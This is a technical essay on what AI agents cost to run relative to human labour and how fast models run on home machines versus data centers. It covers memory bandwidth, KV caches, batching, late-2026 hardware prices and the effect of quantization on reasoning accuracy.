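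A critic of Ord's method estimated costs by multiplying the token counts in METR's records of individual runs by typical prices. When GPT-5 succeeded at a task of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Ord's method puts the budget needed to reach a horizon in that range at more than $10. Across successive models, successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

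These percentages probably make the models look cheaper than they are, since an agent is more likely to succeed on tasks that are cheap for it. The prices are also approximate, because METR's records don't separate input from output tokens. But when the critic included failed runs, costs rose noticeably only for a few models, mainly OpenAI's early reasoning models. Ord's dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to what a typical task costs, but his observation that extra money buys less and less near a model's limit still holds.

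### Larger tasks or more computation for the same task

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons why an agent can cost more to run. It may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the task. Greenblatt would use the term "inference scaling" only for the second, which is narrower than its usual meaning.

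The cost of human labor rises in proportion to the length of the task, since an engineer charges about ten times as much for ten hours as for one. Greenblatt expects an AI agent's cost to rise similarly up to some task length and much faster beyond it. A better model can raise that length, so that it completes longer tasks for the same share of the human cost.

In the example below, a person costs $120 an hour and the model costs an average of $2 per million tokens.

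| Case | Human time | Tokens | Cost of the agent | Cost of a person | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 hour | 1.5 million | $3 | $120 | 2.5% |
| Larger task | 10 hours | 15 million | $30 | $1,200 | 2.5% |
| More computation for the same task | 1 hour | 15 million | $30 | $120 | 25% |

Token use rises tenfold in both of the lower rows. An agent that moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks still costs the same relative to a person, but one that needs ten times as many tokens for a one-hour task loses much of its price advantage. If its token use then quadrupled, it would cost as much as the person.

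Greenblatt illustrated the idea with curves drawn from invented data, but he suspected that progress during 2025 came mostly from models completing larger tasks at a similar share of the human cost. He thought some results were exceptions, such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more computation relative to human effort. The costs of individual runs in METR's data support his view for software tasks. The pattern could be different for work with vague goals, because an agent that doesn't know what its user wants may use many tokens on the wrong approach.

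The 2026 figures allow a rough estimate for the newest models. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, the rate in AISI's network exercise, a 27-hour task takes about 40 million tokens. These would cost about $80 at $2 per million, compared with $3,240 for a person. Even at $10 per million and MirrorCode's higher rate of about 8 million tokens per human hour, the agent would cost around $2,200, or two thirds as much as the person. The estimate combines different models and kinds of task, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but routine use at the frontier still seems cheaper than human labour.

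Models can also make good use of larger token budgets than they once could. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget 20-fold lengthened the time horizon only sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work rose from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million tokens. Part of the longer horizon therefore came from more computation per hour of work. These figures are limits, as on Ord's chart, and the agents may have used much less on most tasks.

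METR (2026) compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated the budget above which people make more progress. METR estimates that each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outperformed people on small budgets, but people overtook them at a budget of $3,000 or less. Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant access to four servers with Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. Someone trying to repeat this at home would lack the hardware to run both the model and the experiments.

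### What the difference means for a home machine

Suppose that a home machine takes two hours to do what a person does in one. If models progress to ten-hour tasks at the same number of tokens per human hour, the machine takes 20 hours. A crash or a power cut becomes more likely over that time, but the machine is still half as fast as a person, and its owner can use the new ability by waiting. If the improvement instead comes from using ten times as many tokens on a one-hour task, the machine takes 20 hours to do one hour of human work. In that case the model's ability depends directly on how much computation its user can supply, and a data center has a much larger advantage.

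Costs in dollars can hide growth in token use. If the price per token falls tenfold while an agent uses ten times as many tokens for each hour of human work, the agent's cost relative to a human's stays the same. A company that pays by the token spends no more than before, but a home machine has to process ten times as many tokens. The steady 3% in METR's data is therefore good evidence that agents have remained affordable, but weaker evidence that the computation per hour of human work has stopped growing.

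## What one local machine can run, and how fast

A language model handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt, which for an agent is its whole history so far. All of this text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. It loads a block of weights from memory, applies it to every token in the prompt, and moves on to the next block.

During decode, the model writes its answer by calculating a probability for every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the chip has to finish each token before starting the next, and its internal memory is far too small to hold the whole model, it has to fetch all the active weights from main memory again for every token.

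Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, compare the two phases by counting how many operations a chip performs for the data it moves. Most of the work consists of multiplying a table of weights, with m rows and d columns, by the numbers that represent L tokens. This takes 2mdL operations, and the chip moves md + dL + mL numbers, so the ratio is

2mdL ÷ (md + dL + mL)

For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, processing a single token takes about 2 operations per number moved, and processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,400. Data-center chips can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so they spend prefill calculating but mostly wait for memory during decode.

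New hardware can speed up prompt processing much more than writing. Apple (2026) says that its M5 Ultra desktop chip processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra, but its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second, is only 50% higher. An owner who upgrades should wait much less for a long document to load, but the model will write only about one and a half times as fast.

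### The speed ceiling

If every new token requires one reading of the active weights, the fastest possible speed for a single stream of text is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and the machine reads all 13.5 for every token. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts from Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits each, it takes up 17.5 gigabytes, but the machine reads only about 1.5 gigabytes per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an example of the largest open-weight models, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Quilici and colleagues. At 4 bits each, its weights take up 800 gigabytes, and the machine reads 24.5 gigabytes per token.

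TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists the card's bandwidth as 1.79 terabytes per second. Apple gives 1.2 terabytes per second for the M5 Ultra and 614 gigabytes per second for the M5 Max, the two chip options for its Mac Studio desktop. The last three columns show the ceiling in tokens per second with 4-bit weights, which reduce accuracy somewhat.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Dense, 27 billion | Mixture of experts, 3 billion active | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
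|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 133 | 1,193 | Does not fit |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 45 | 409 | Does not fit |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 89 | 800 | Does not fit |

The RTX 5090 has the least memory and the highest speed. A Mac Studio with the M5 Max can hold models four times as large, but its maximum speed on the 27-billion-parameter model is about a third of the RTX 5090's. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a machine because they need a lot of memory, but little of it has to be read for each token.

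Real speeds are lower than these ceilings because the machine also spends time on calculations, on moving data between parts of the chip and on choosing each token. These delays matter most when the ceiling is very high, so an RTX 5090 is unlikely to reach 1,193 tokens per second. Model files also tend to take up more than 4 bits per weight, because they contain scaling factors and may keep some weights at higher precision.

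An ordinary small computer can still produce usable speeds. Tsai (2026) quotes the technology writer Federico Viticci in *Mac Studio 2026*, who gives about 17 tokens per second for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B on Apple's basic M4 Mac mini. Its 16 gigabytes of memory are slightly less than the weights need at 4 bits, so at that precision the machine would have to read some of them from disk. A dense model of the same size would run much slower on it.

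Speculative decoding lets a model generate more than one token each time it reads its weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If the large model accepts two predicted tokens on average and adds one of its own, each reading of the weights yields three tokens instead of one. The text can be as good as before, because the large model rejects predictions that don't match what it would have generated. Home machines and servers can both use this method, but it helps most when a chip has spare computing power, as it does with a single stream.

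### Running a trillion-parameter model at home

Even a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory is too small for the largest open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 493 gigabytes in a 4-bit format that averages 4.8 bits per parameter. The model and its working data don't fit together on one machine, as Apple's machine learning team acknowledges in TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the model "runs great" on the new Mac Studios, but Meta's setup guide calls for two machines with 512 gigabytes each or four with 256.

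Two 512-gigabyte machines could also hold DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits, with roughly 200 gigabytes to spare. If each machine stores half of the model's layers, they still read a total of 24.5 gigabytes per token, one after the other, so the ceiling is 49 tokens per second. If they split each layer and read their halves at the same time, the ceiling doubles to 98, but they must exchange data many times per token. Apple says that four linked Mac Studios are up to three times as fast as one, which suggests that communication reduces the theoretical speed by at least a quarter.

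Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Running it would take three such machines, which would generate at most 23 tokens per second if they worked in turn. A small office could set this up, but it would cost far more than a typical workstation. Data centers also have to spread models of this size over several machines. Quilici and colleagues found that the closely related Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server with Nvidia's B200 chips.

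### How much memory a long context needs

The weights are not the only thing in memory. A model consists of layers, which process the text one after another. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, and then draws on their values. It keeps both lists in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The size of the cache in bytes is

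2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The heads are parts of a layer that process different relationships in the text, and several heads can share one set of keys and values to save space.

Suppose the dense 27-billion-parameter model has realistic dimensions for its size: 64 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, with each number stored in 2 bytes. Every token then adds 262,144 bytes to the cache, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 26 gigabytes, almost twice as much as the weights. On an RTX 5090, the weights leave 18.5 gigabytes free, enough for at most 70,000 tokens. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. This model would need 79 gigabytes of cache for 300,000 tokens and 262 gigabytes for a million, if it could handle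 contexts that long.

A long cache also slows the model down, because the machine reads it along with the weights for every new token. The ceiling becomes

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache)

On the M5 Ultra, a context of 100,000 tokens reduces the dense model's ceiling from 89 tokens per second to 30. On the RTX 5090, a context of 60,000 tokens reduces it from 133 to 61. An agent therefore slows down as it works and its context grows.

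Developers have found ways to shrink the cache. Zhao and Liu compare several designs for a model with 48 layers. By the formula, the standard design needs 39 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores one compressed list per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values. With 512 numbers in each list, the cache shrinks to 5 gigabytes. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B, some layers keep a summary that doesn't grow with the text. These designs help home machines as much as servers, and an owner who plans to run agents should compare cache sizes as well as parameter counts.

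### From tokens per second to hours and days

At 50 tokens per second, a task that requires 2 million generated tokens takes about 11 hours, so an owner could run it overnight. That speed is just above the M5 Max's ceiling for the dense model with an empty cache, and about the same as the ceiling for DeepSeek V4 Pro on two Mac Studios working in turn. The Mac mini, at 17 tokens per second, would take 33 hours.

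Processing the agent's input adds to the writing time. In the earlier example, an agent wrote 20,000 tokens over 50 turns and read 2.95 million, most of them repeated from earlier turns. A hundred such sessions would produce the 2 million tokens. With a KV cache, the machine would process only about 9 million new input tokens across those sessions. Each takes about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion for the dense model, so a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second in practice would need about 1.3 hours. If the machine lost its cache after every turn, processing all 295 million input tokens would take 44 hours, four times as long as the writing.

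If 100 agents in a data center each generate 2 million tokens at 50 tokens per second, and none has to wait for another, they all finish in the same 11 hours. A home machine that generates the same 200 million tokens in a single stream at that speed takes about 46 days. The quality is the same if both use the same model at the same precision.

But Ord estimates that teams lose efficiency, so that 100 agents achieve only as much as one agent with 10 to 25 times the tokens of each member. A single agent would then need 20 to 50 million tokens, if it could keep track of so much work. At the same speed, that would take about 5 to 12 days, which is much longer than 11 hours but far less than 46 days.

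### Why many streams cost little more than one

When a chip has fetched a block of weights, it can apply them to several streams of text before fetching the next block. This is batching. The streams can be different customers' conversations or several attempts at the same problem, and each gets one new token per pass. With B streams, the combined ceiling is

tokens per second = B × memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + B × bytes of KV cache per stream)

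All the streams share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. The table gives the upper limits for the dense 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 when each stream has a context of 4,000 tokens.

| Streams at once | Memory needed | Tokens per second, each stream | Tokens per second, all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 GB | 123 | 123 |
| 4 | 17.7 GB | 101 | 405 |
| 8 | 21.9 GB | 82 | 654 |
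| 16 | 30.3 GB | 59 | 946 |

Sixteen streams together produce nearly eight times as many tokens per second as one, although each stream runs at about half speed. Running 1,000 attempts at a problem, of 4,000 tokens each, takes at least 9 hours one at a time, while running them 16 at a time takes about 70 minutes. The card uses somewhat more electricity per second but far less per token. Repeated attempts are therefore much more practical at home than the speed of a single stream suggests, provided that the owner can recognise the right answer.

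In this example, the card runs out of memory before it reaches its computing limit. At 100 trillion operations per second, it could calculate about 1,850 tokens per second, twice as many as the 16 streams produce. With a smaller cache per stream, the owner could add streams until they reached that limit. After that, each additional stream would slow the others, and total output would stop growing.

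A phone or a thin laptop that writes a single answer also spends most of its time waiting for memory, so it can use the idle computing power for further attempts. But its model has to be small. Most consumer laptops have only 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory (Ackerman, 2026, *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*), and the operating system and other programs need part of that. Heat and battery life also limit how long such a device can run at full speed.

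Batching helps agents with long contexts much less, because they can't share most of their caches. In the 100-agent job, a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory can run 50 agents at once if their contexts average 20,000 tokens. Together they produce up to 218 tokens per second, enough to finish the 200 million tokens in about 11 days. If the contexts average 100,000 tokens, only 18 agents fit, and they produce 44 tokens per second in total. The job then takes 52 days, compared with 77 days if the agents run one at a time. At that length, the machine spends nearly all its time reading caches, so adding agents hardly increases total speed.

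A mixture of experts also benefits less from a small batch, because different tokens need different experts, the groups of parameters among which the model chooses. Sixteen streams may therefore require reading far more weights per pass than one stream. The savings become large when there are enough streams to keep every expert in use. With 384 streams, a server that read all 800 gigabytes of DeepSeek V4 Pro on every pass would read only about 2 gigabytes of weights per token, compared with 24.5 for a single user at home, so a company with hundreds of customers can run the model at a lower cost per token.

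Tom's Hardware explains that a provider gets the most tokens out of each chip by serving many clients at once. An individual rarely has that many requests, and the machine sits idle when its owner sleeps or works on something else. A $5,000 card that generates 123 tokens per second in one stream, nonstop for three years, produces 11.6 billion tokens at a hardware cost of 43 cents per million. With 16 streams, the cost falls to about 6 cents. With one stream for only two hours a day, it rises to more than $5. These figures leave out electricity and the rest of the computer, but they show that the cost per token depends more on how much the card is used than on its purchase price.

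### What agents demand of servers

Agents place heavy demands on data centers too. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* reports that the median request in the full set of sessions recorded for the AgentX benchmark contains 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent started sub-agents. The dense model in the earlier example would need 37 gigabytes of cache for one median request, more than the entire memory of an RTX 5090.

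Quilici and colleagues replayed 384 sessions at the same time on eight Nvidia B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The chips' own memory could cache about 43 million tokens, and 91% of the input was already cached there. Eight B200 chips, with two thirds as much memory, handled 196 sessions. Their own memory could cache only 22 million tokens and already held 73% of the input, while the server's slower main memory held almost another 20%. The B300s could cache about twice as much, probably because the model's weights take up the same space on both servers, which leaves all the extra memory for caching.

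Dividing this cache badly can slow a system down. In a test with another large model, MiniMax M3, one arrangement gave each of four groups of chips a private part of the cache. When a session returned to a group that didn't hold its cache, the system had to process the session's whole history again, up to 300,000 tokens. This arrangement delivered 60% of the throughput of a simpler one, and users waited more than three times as long for the first token. Someone running one agent at home avoids the problem, since the cache can stay in memory from one turn to the next.

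The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its benchmark AA-AgentPerf to measure how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. Simulated agents repeat real coding sessions of up to 200 turns, and the firm adds agents until the system misses its targets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three levels of service require 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second per agent, with at most 10, 5 and 3 seconds before the first token. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt, counting only the power used by the AI chips and their memory, not cooling or networking. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports large gains from Nvidia's Hopper chips to the newer Blackwell generation, and further gains when many chips work together in a rack.

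By this standard, two linked Mac Studios might provide the slowest level of service for one agent. Their ceiling of 49 tokens per second with an empty cache is above 20 but below 60, although a long new prompt could easily take more than 10 seconds to process. A data center can go much faster because it can split a model across many chips that read their parts of the weights at the same time. For gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model, Artificial Analysis plans a level of 2,000 tokens per second. At that speed, a single agent would write 2 million tokens in 17 minutes. Batching at home can't speed up a single chain of reasoning this way.

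Requests in AA-AgentPerf average about 27,000 input tokens, less than a fifth of the AgentX median. The AA-AgentPerf agents worked on issues in public software projects, while the AgentX sessions come from the staff of a research firm, who may give their agents longer and more varied work. A machine that runs the shorter sessions well may have too little memory for the longer ones.

Data centers are quickly gaining capacity for this work. Using its Inference Performance Index and chip sales figures, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold (*Data Insights*, November 2026). The capacity to run agents per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold. More memory per chip and better software are likely reasons. In the AgentX tests on Qwen3.5, B300 chips using 4-bit numbers gave 12 times as much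 performance per dollar as the older H100.

Local machines have improved more slowly by the measures that matter for a single stream. Between the M3 Ultra of March 2025 and the M5 Ultra of late 2026, the Mac Studio's memory bandwidth rose by half and its maximum memory stayed at 512 gigabytes. Epoch AI's figure is a worldwide total that includes newly built data centers. It means providers can run many more agents at once or let each customer use more tokens, though not that any one customer's agent runs 4.6 times as fast. To do the same, the owner of a home machine has to buy another one.

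### Late-2026 prices and the memory shortage

Buying another machine has become much more expensive. Machines for local AI, such as Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop, need unusually large amounts of memory, and demand for memory chips has outrun supply. Memory costs rose by roughly 350% in a year, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by TechRadar.

| Machine | Earlier price | Price in late 2026 |
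|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB, card only | $1,999 at launch in January 2025 | $5,000 or more |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 at launch | $6,995 |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | $9,499 in March 2025, with M3 Ultra | $22,299, with M5 Ultra |

Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) is the source for the RTX 5090's launch price, and it found none for sale in the United States for less than $4,288. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* puts the minimum higher, at $5,000. In Germany, the cheapest one cost over €5,200 in September, two and a half times Nvidia's list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Prices of cheaper cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest available prices in ten countries, found that prices rose 35% across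 graphics cards in three months.

Nvidia responded to the shortage with a DGX Spark that has only 64 gigabytes of memory. It costs $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the 128-gigabyte version cost at launch (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*). The 64-gigabyte version can easily hold either of the two smaller models in the speed table, and buyers can link several machines over a fast network connection to run larger ones. Nvidia-based laptops with up to 128 gigabytes cost as much as $6,000, according to Ackerman.

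Apple stopped selling the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio in March 2026 and the 256-gigabyte version by May because it was short of memory. Both are available again with the M5 Ultra. Upgrading from 96 to 256 gigabytes costs $25 for each additional gigabyte, and upgrading from 256 to 512 costs about $45. Four machines with 256 gigabytes each cost about $43,200, slightly less than two with 512. The basic M5 Ultra, with 96 gigabytes, is enough to run a 27-billion-parameter model with a long context. It costs $5,499, not much more than an RTX 5090 graphics card on its own.

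Running a trillion-parameter model locally is a poor bargain for a single user at current prices. Two 512-gigabyte Mac Studios cost about $44,600. If they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at 49 tokens per second continuously for three years, the hardware alone would cost almost $10 per million tokens. Speculative decoding or a few parallel streams would lower that figure, but idle hours would raise it. Privacy or independence from a provider could still justify the expense. Nvidia's large desktop machine, the GB300 DGX Station, costs almost $91,100, and its 748 gigabytes of memory can't quite hold DeepSeek V4 Pro's 4-bit weights.

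Data centers face the same memory shortage, but the price increases announced for them so far are smaller. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its biggest customers that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory prices. Those servers were already expensive, but a provider can spread the increase over hundreds of simultaneous users. The buyer of a DGX Spark pays 75% more than at launch for the same 128 gigabytes of memory and the same speed.

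## Compressing models with quantization

Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, is the cheapest way to run a larger model at home at late-2026 memory prices. It makes the model smaller and faster but introduces a small error into nearly every weight.

### Rounding a block of weights

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, from 0 to 15. A quantization program therefore divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32 to 128, and spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in each block. The gap between two levels is the block's scale:

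scale = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

For each weight, the program subtracts the block's smallest weight, divides by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. It stores the scale and the smallest weight once per block. To use the weights, the chip multiplies each stored number by the scale and adds back the smallest weight.

In this example, a block contains eight weights between −0.30 and 0.45, so the scale is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05.

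| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Rebuilt weight | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

No error can exceed 0.025, half the scale. At 3 bits the scale would be 0.107, so errors could be more than twice as large. A single outlier does even more damage. If the last weight were 3.00 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit scale would be 0.22, and the other seven weights would share just three values. Small blocks limit this damage to an outlier's neighbours, but they need more scales, which the earlier memory formula left out:

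memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8 + scales, offsets and any parts kept at higher precision

Storing a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit smallest weight for every block of 128 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight. A 4-bit model with 27 billion parameters then takes 14.3 gigabytes instead of 13.5, or 16.9 with blocks of 32. Programs also leave some layers at 16 bits, which is one reason the models compressed to 4 bits in *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) shrank by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4.

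GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, improve on simple rounding by running sample text through the model. GPTQ works layer by layer, adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors from those it has. AWQ identifies the weights that affect the output most and rescales them so that rounding changes them less. The choice of sample text can greatly affect the compressed model's quality, even at the same number of bits. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to compress the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B to 3 bits. Average accuracy was 28% with Wikipedia as the sample text and 65% with the model's own mathematical reasoning.

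### Models trained for 4 bits or fewer

GPTQ and AWQ compress a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead rounds the weights for each calculation during training but updates a high-precision copy of them, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Lian and colleagues found that this kept Qwen3-4B at 68% accuracy at 3 bits, compared with 73% for the original, and that no method of compressing the finished model did as well.

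Developers of the largest open-weight models now do this themselves. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained its model's experts to work with 4-bit weights after pre-training. Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking, explaining on its Kimi site that quantization often causes large performance losses in models that write very long outputs. Moonshot measured all of the model's published scores at 4 bits. NVIDIA reports that low-precision training of the later Kimi K3 began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

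Running these models at 4 bits therefore loses nothing compared with the published results. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Awni Hannun, a developer of the software MLX, who ran Kimi K2 Thinking in its original format on two 512-gigabyte Mac Studios at about 15 tokens per second. The model has a trillion parameters, and *kimi k2 thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gives its file size as 594 gigabytes, or about 4.75 bits per parameter.

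However, such models are already published at 4 bits, so a home user can't shrink them to a quarter of their published size. To make Kimi K3 much smaller than 1.4 terabytes, the user would have to use 3 or 2 bits, where the losses are usually larger.

Ternary models go further by restricting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. This takes about 1.58 bits per weight, so 27 billion weights would fit in 5.3 gigabytes. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a model trained with ternary weights from the start, but it has only 132 million parameters, far too few to show whether a ternary model could match a good 4-bit one on long reasoning tasks.

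### Keeping experts in slower memory

If a mixture-of-experts model is still too large to fit in fast memory after quantization, its owner can split it between fast and slow memory. The parts that every token uses stay in fast memory. The machine fetches the other experts from ordinary computer memory or a solid-state drive when a token needs them.

*DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) applies this to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model in the 750-billion-parameter class, on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. The layers that every token uses take up about 7.4 gigabytes. The laptop's drive holds the experts at 2 to 4 bits per weight, in records of roughly 12 to 20 megabytes each. The developers chose the bit widths by comparing each layer's output using compressed experts with its output using the original ones.

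The cost in speed depends on how much the machine must fetch:

extra seconds per token = bytes fetched from slow memory ÷ bandwidth of slow memory

According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, 92 of the model's 93 layers have 896 experts each, and each token uses 16 experts in each of those layers. The listed dimensions imply about 33 million weights per expert, so each token needs 49 billion expert weights, or 26 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per weight. A fast consumer drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would take 3.7 seconds to read the weights for one token. At that rate, an agent would need about 85 days to write 2 million tokens. If the machine already had half of the required experts in fast memory, the agent would still need six weeks.

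Processing input is slow too. A 1,600-token tool result would activate nearly every expert, so the machine would have to read almost the whole 1.4-terabyte file, which takes more than three minutes per turn.

Offloading works much better with a medium-sized model and ordinary computer memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and takes up about 65 gigabytes at 4.25 bits. Desktop memory with a bandwidth of 90 gigabytes per second could supply all the active weights about 17 times per second. Keeping the most frequently used parts on a graphics card would raise that speed. The owner of an RTX 5090 can thus run a model twice the size of the card's memory at a useful speed, though the model would run many times faster if it fitted entirely on the card.

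### Losses on reasoning tests

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the change in percentage points after compression with AWQ.

| Parameters | Score at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change at 3 bits |
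|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | −0.8 | −3.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter model solved the same number of AIME problems at 4 bits as at 16. At 3 bits, it lost about 10 points, while QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to rounding, but they compared only one model of each kind at this size.

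Compression can be worthwhile even when it hurts accuracy. At 3 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and it scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

In tests of newer models, quantizing to 4 bits is usually safe, but quantizing to 3 is not. Lian and colleagues tried four methods at 4 bits, and with each one Qwen3-30B's average on six reasoning tests was either above its 16-bit score or less than a point below it. At 3 bits the loss ranged from 0.1 to 10.4 points, depending on the method. Qwen3-4B lost 5 to 27 points at 3 bits, and simple rounding lowered its score by 11 points even at 4 bits. Most of these tests used only 100 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

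### Longer chains of thought

A compressed model can keep its accuracy and still lose some of its speed advantage if it generates more tokens. Liu and colleagues found no clear increase in output length at 4 bits. Lian and colleagues found that the better 4-bit methods increased reasoning tokens by about 4 to 14%, simple rounding by around 43%, and 3-bit quantization by 19 to 292%. In one test, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, even though the 4-bit version could generate each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

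The loss matters less on a home machine that generates one stream of text. The speed ceiling is almost four times as high at 4 bits as at 16, so even a 14% longer answer could arrive more than three times as fast. Going from 4 bits to 3 is much less worthwhile. The ceiling rises by about 30%, but Qwen3-30B with GPTQ generates about 15% more tokens at 3 bits than at 4, which cancels half the gain. Qwen3-4B with AWQ generates about 3.5 times as many tokens at 3 bits as at 4, so it would take more than twice as long to answer.

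Much of the extra text comes from the model second-guessing itself. Quantizing the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model to 3 bits with AWQ cut its accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average chain of thought from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that the 3-bit model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 failures. The 16-bit model did this only 19 times.

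They also compared the two versions' probabilities for each next token. The versions differed most where the 16-bit model was uncertain, often at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. Making 50 such words less likely shortened chains by 12 to 23% on average without lowering average accuracy. Needless changes of direction therefore caused much of the damage, which users can reduce without retraining the model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that targeted fixes also recover much of the accuracy lost at 2 bits. The same pattern may explain why Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, saw endless loops most often in models compressed to fit on consumer cards.

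### Whether small errors compound

Suppose each step of a task has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the result. A run of 1,000 steps then succeeds 37% of the time. If quantization doubles the error rate, the success rate falls to 14%. It is lower still if the error rate also rises during the run, and higher if the model can repair its mistakes.

The clearest evidence that rounding errors build up comes from compressing the KV cache rather than the weights. The model calculates each new key and value partly from cached numbers that are already rounded, so one error feeds into the next. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth and found that the worst errors came from rounding that changed the overall size of a token's key. At about 2.3 bits per number, an older method lowered Phi-4-14B's score on MATH-500 from 84.9% to 74.4%. The paper's method, which corrects those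 sizes, kept it at 84.8%.

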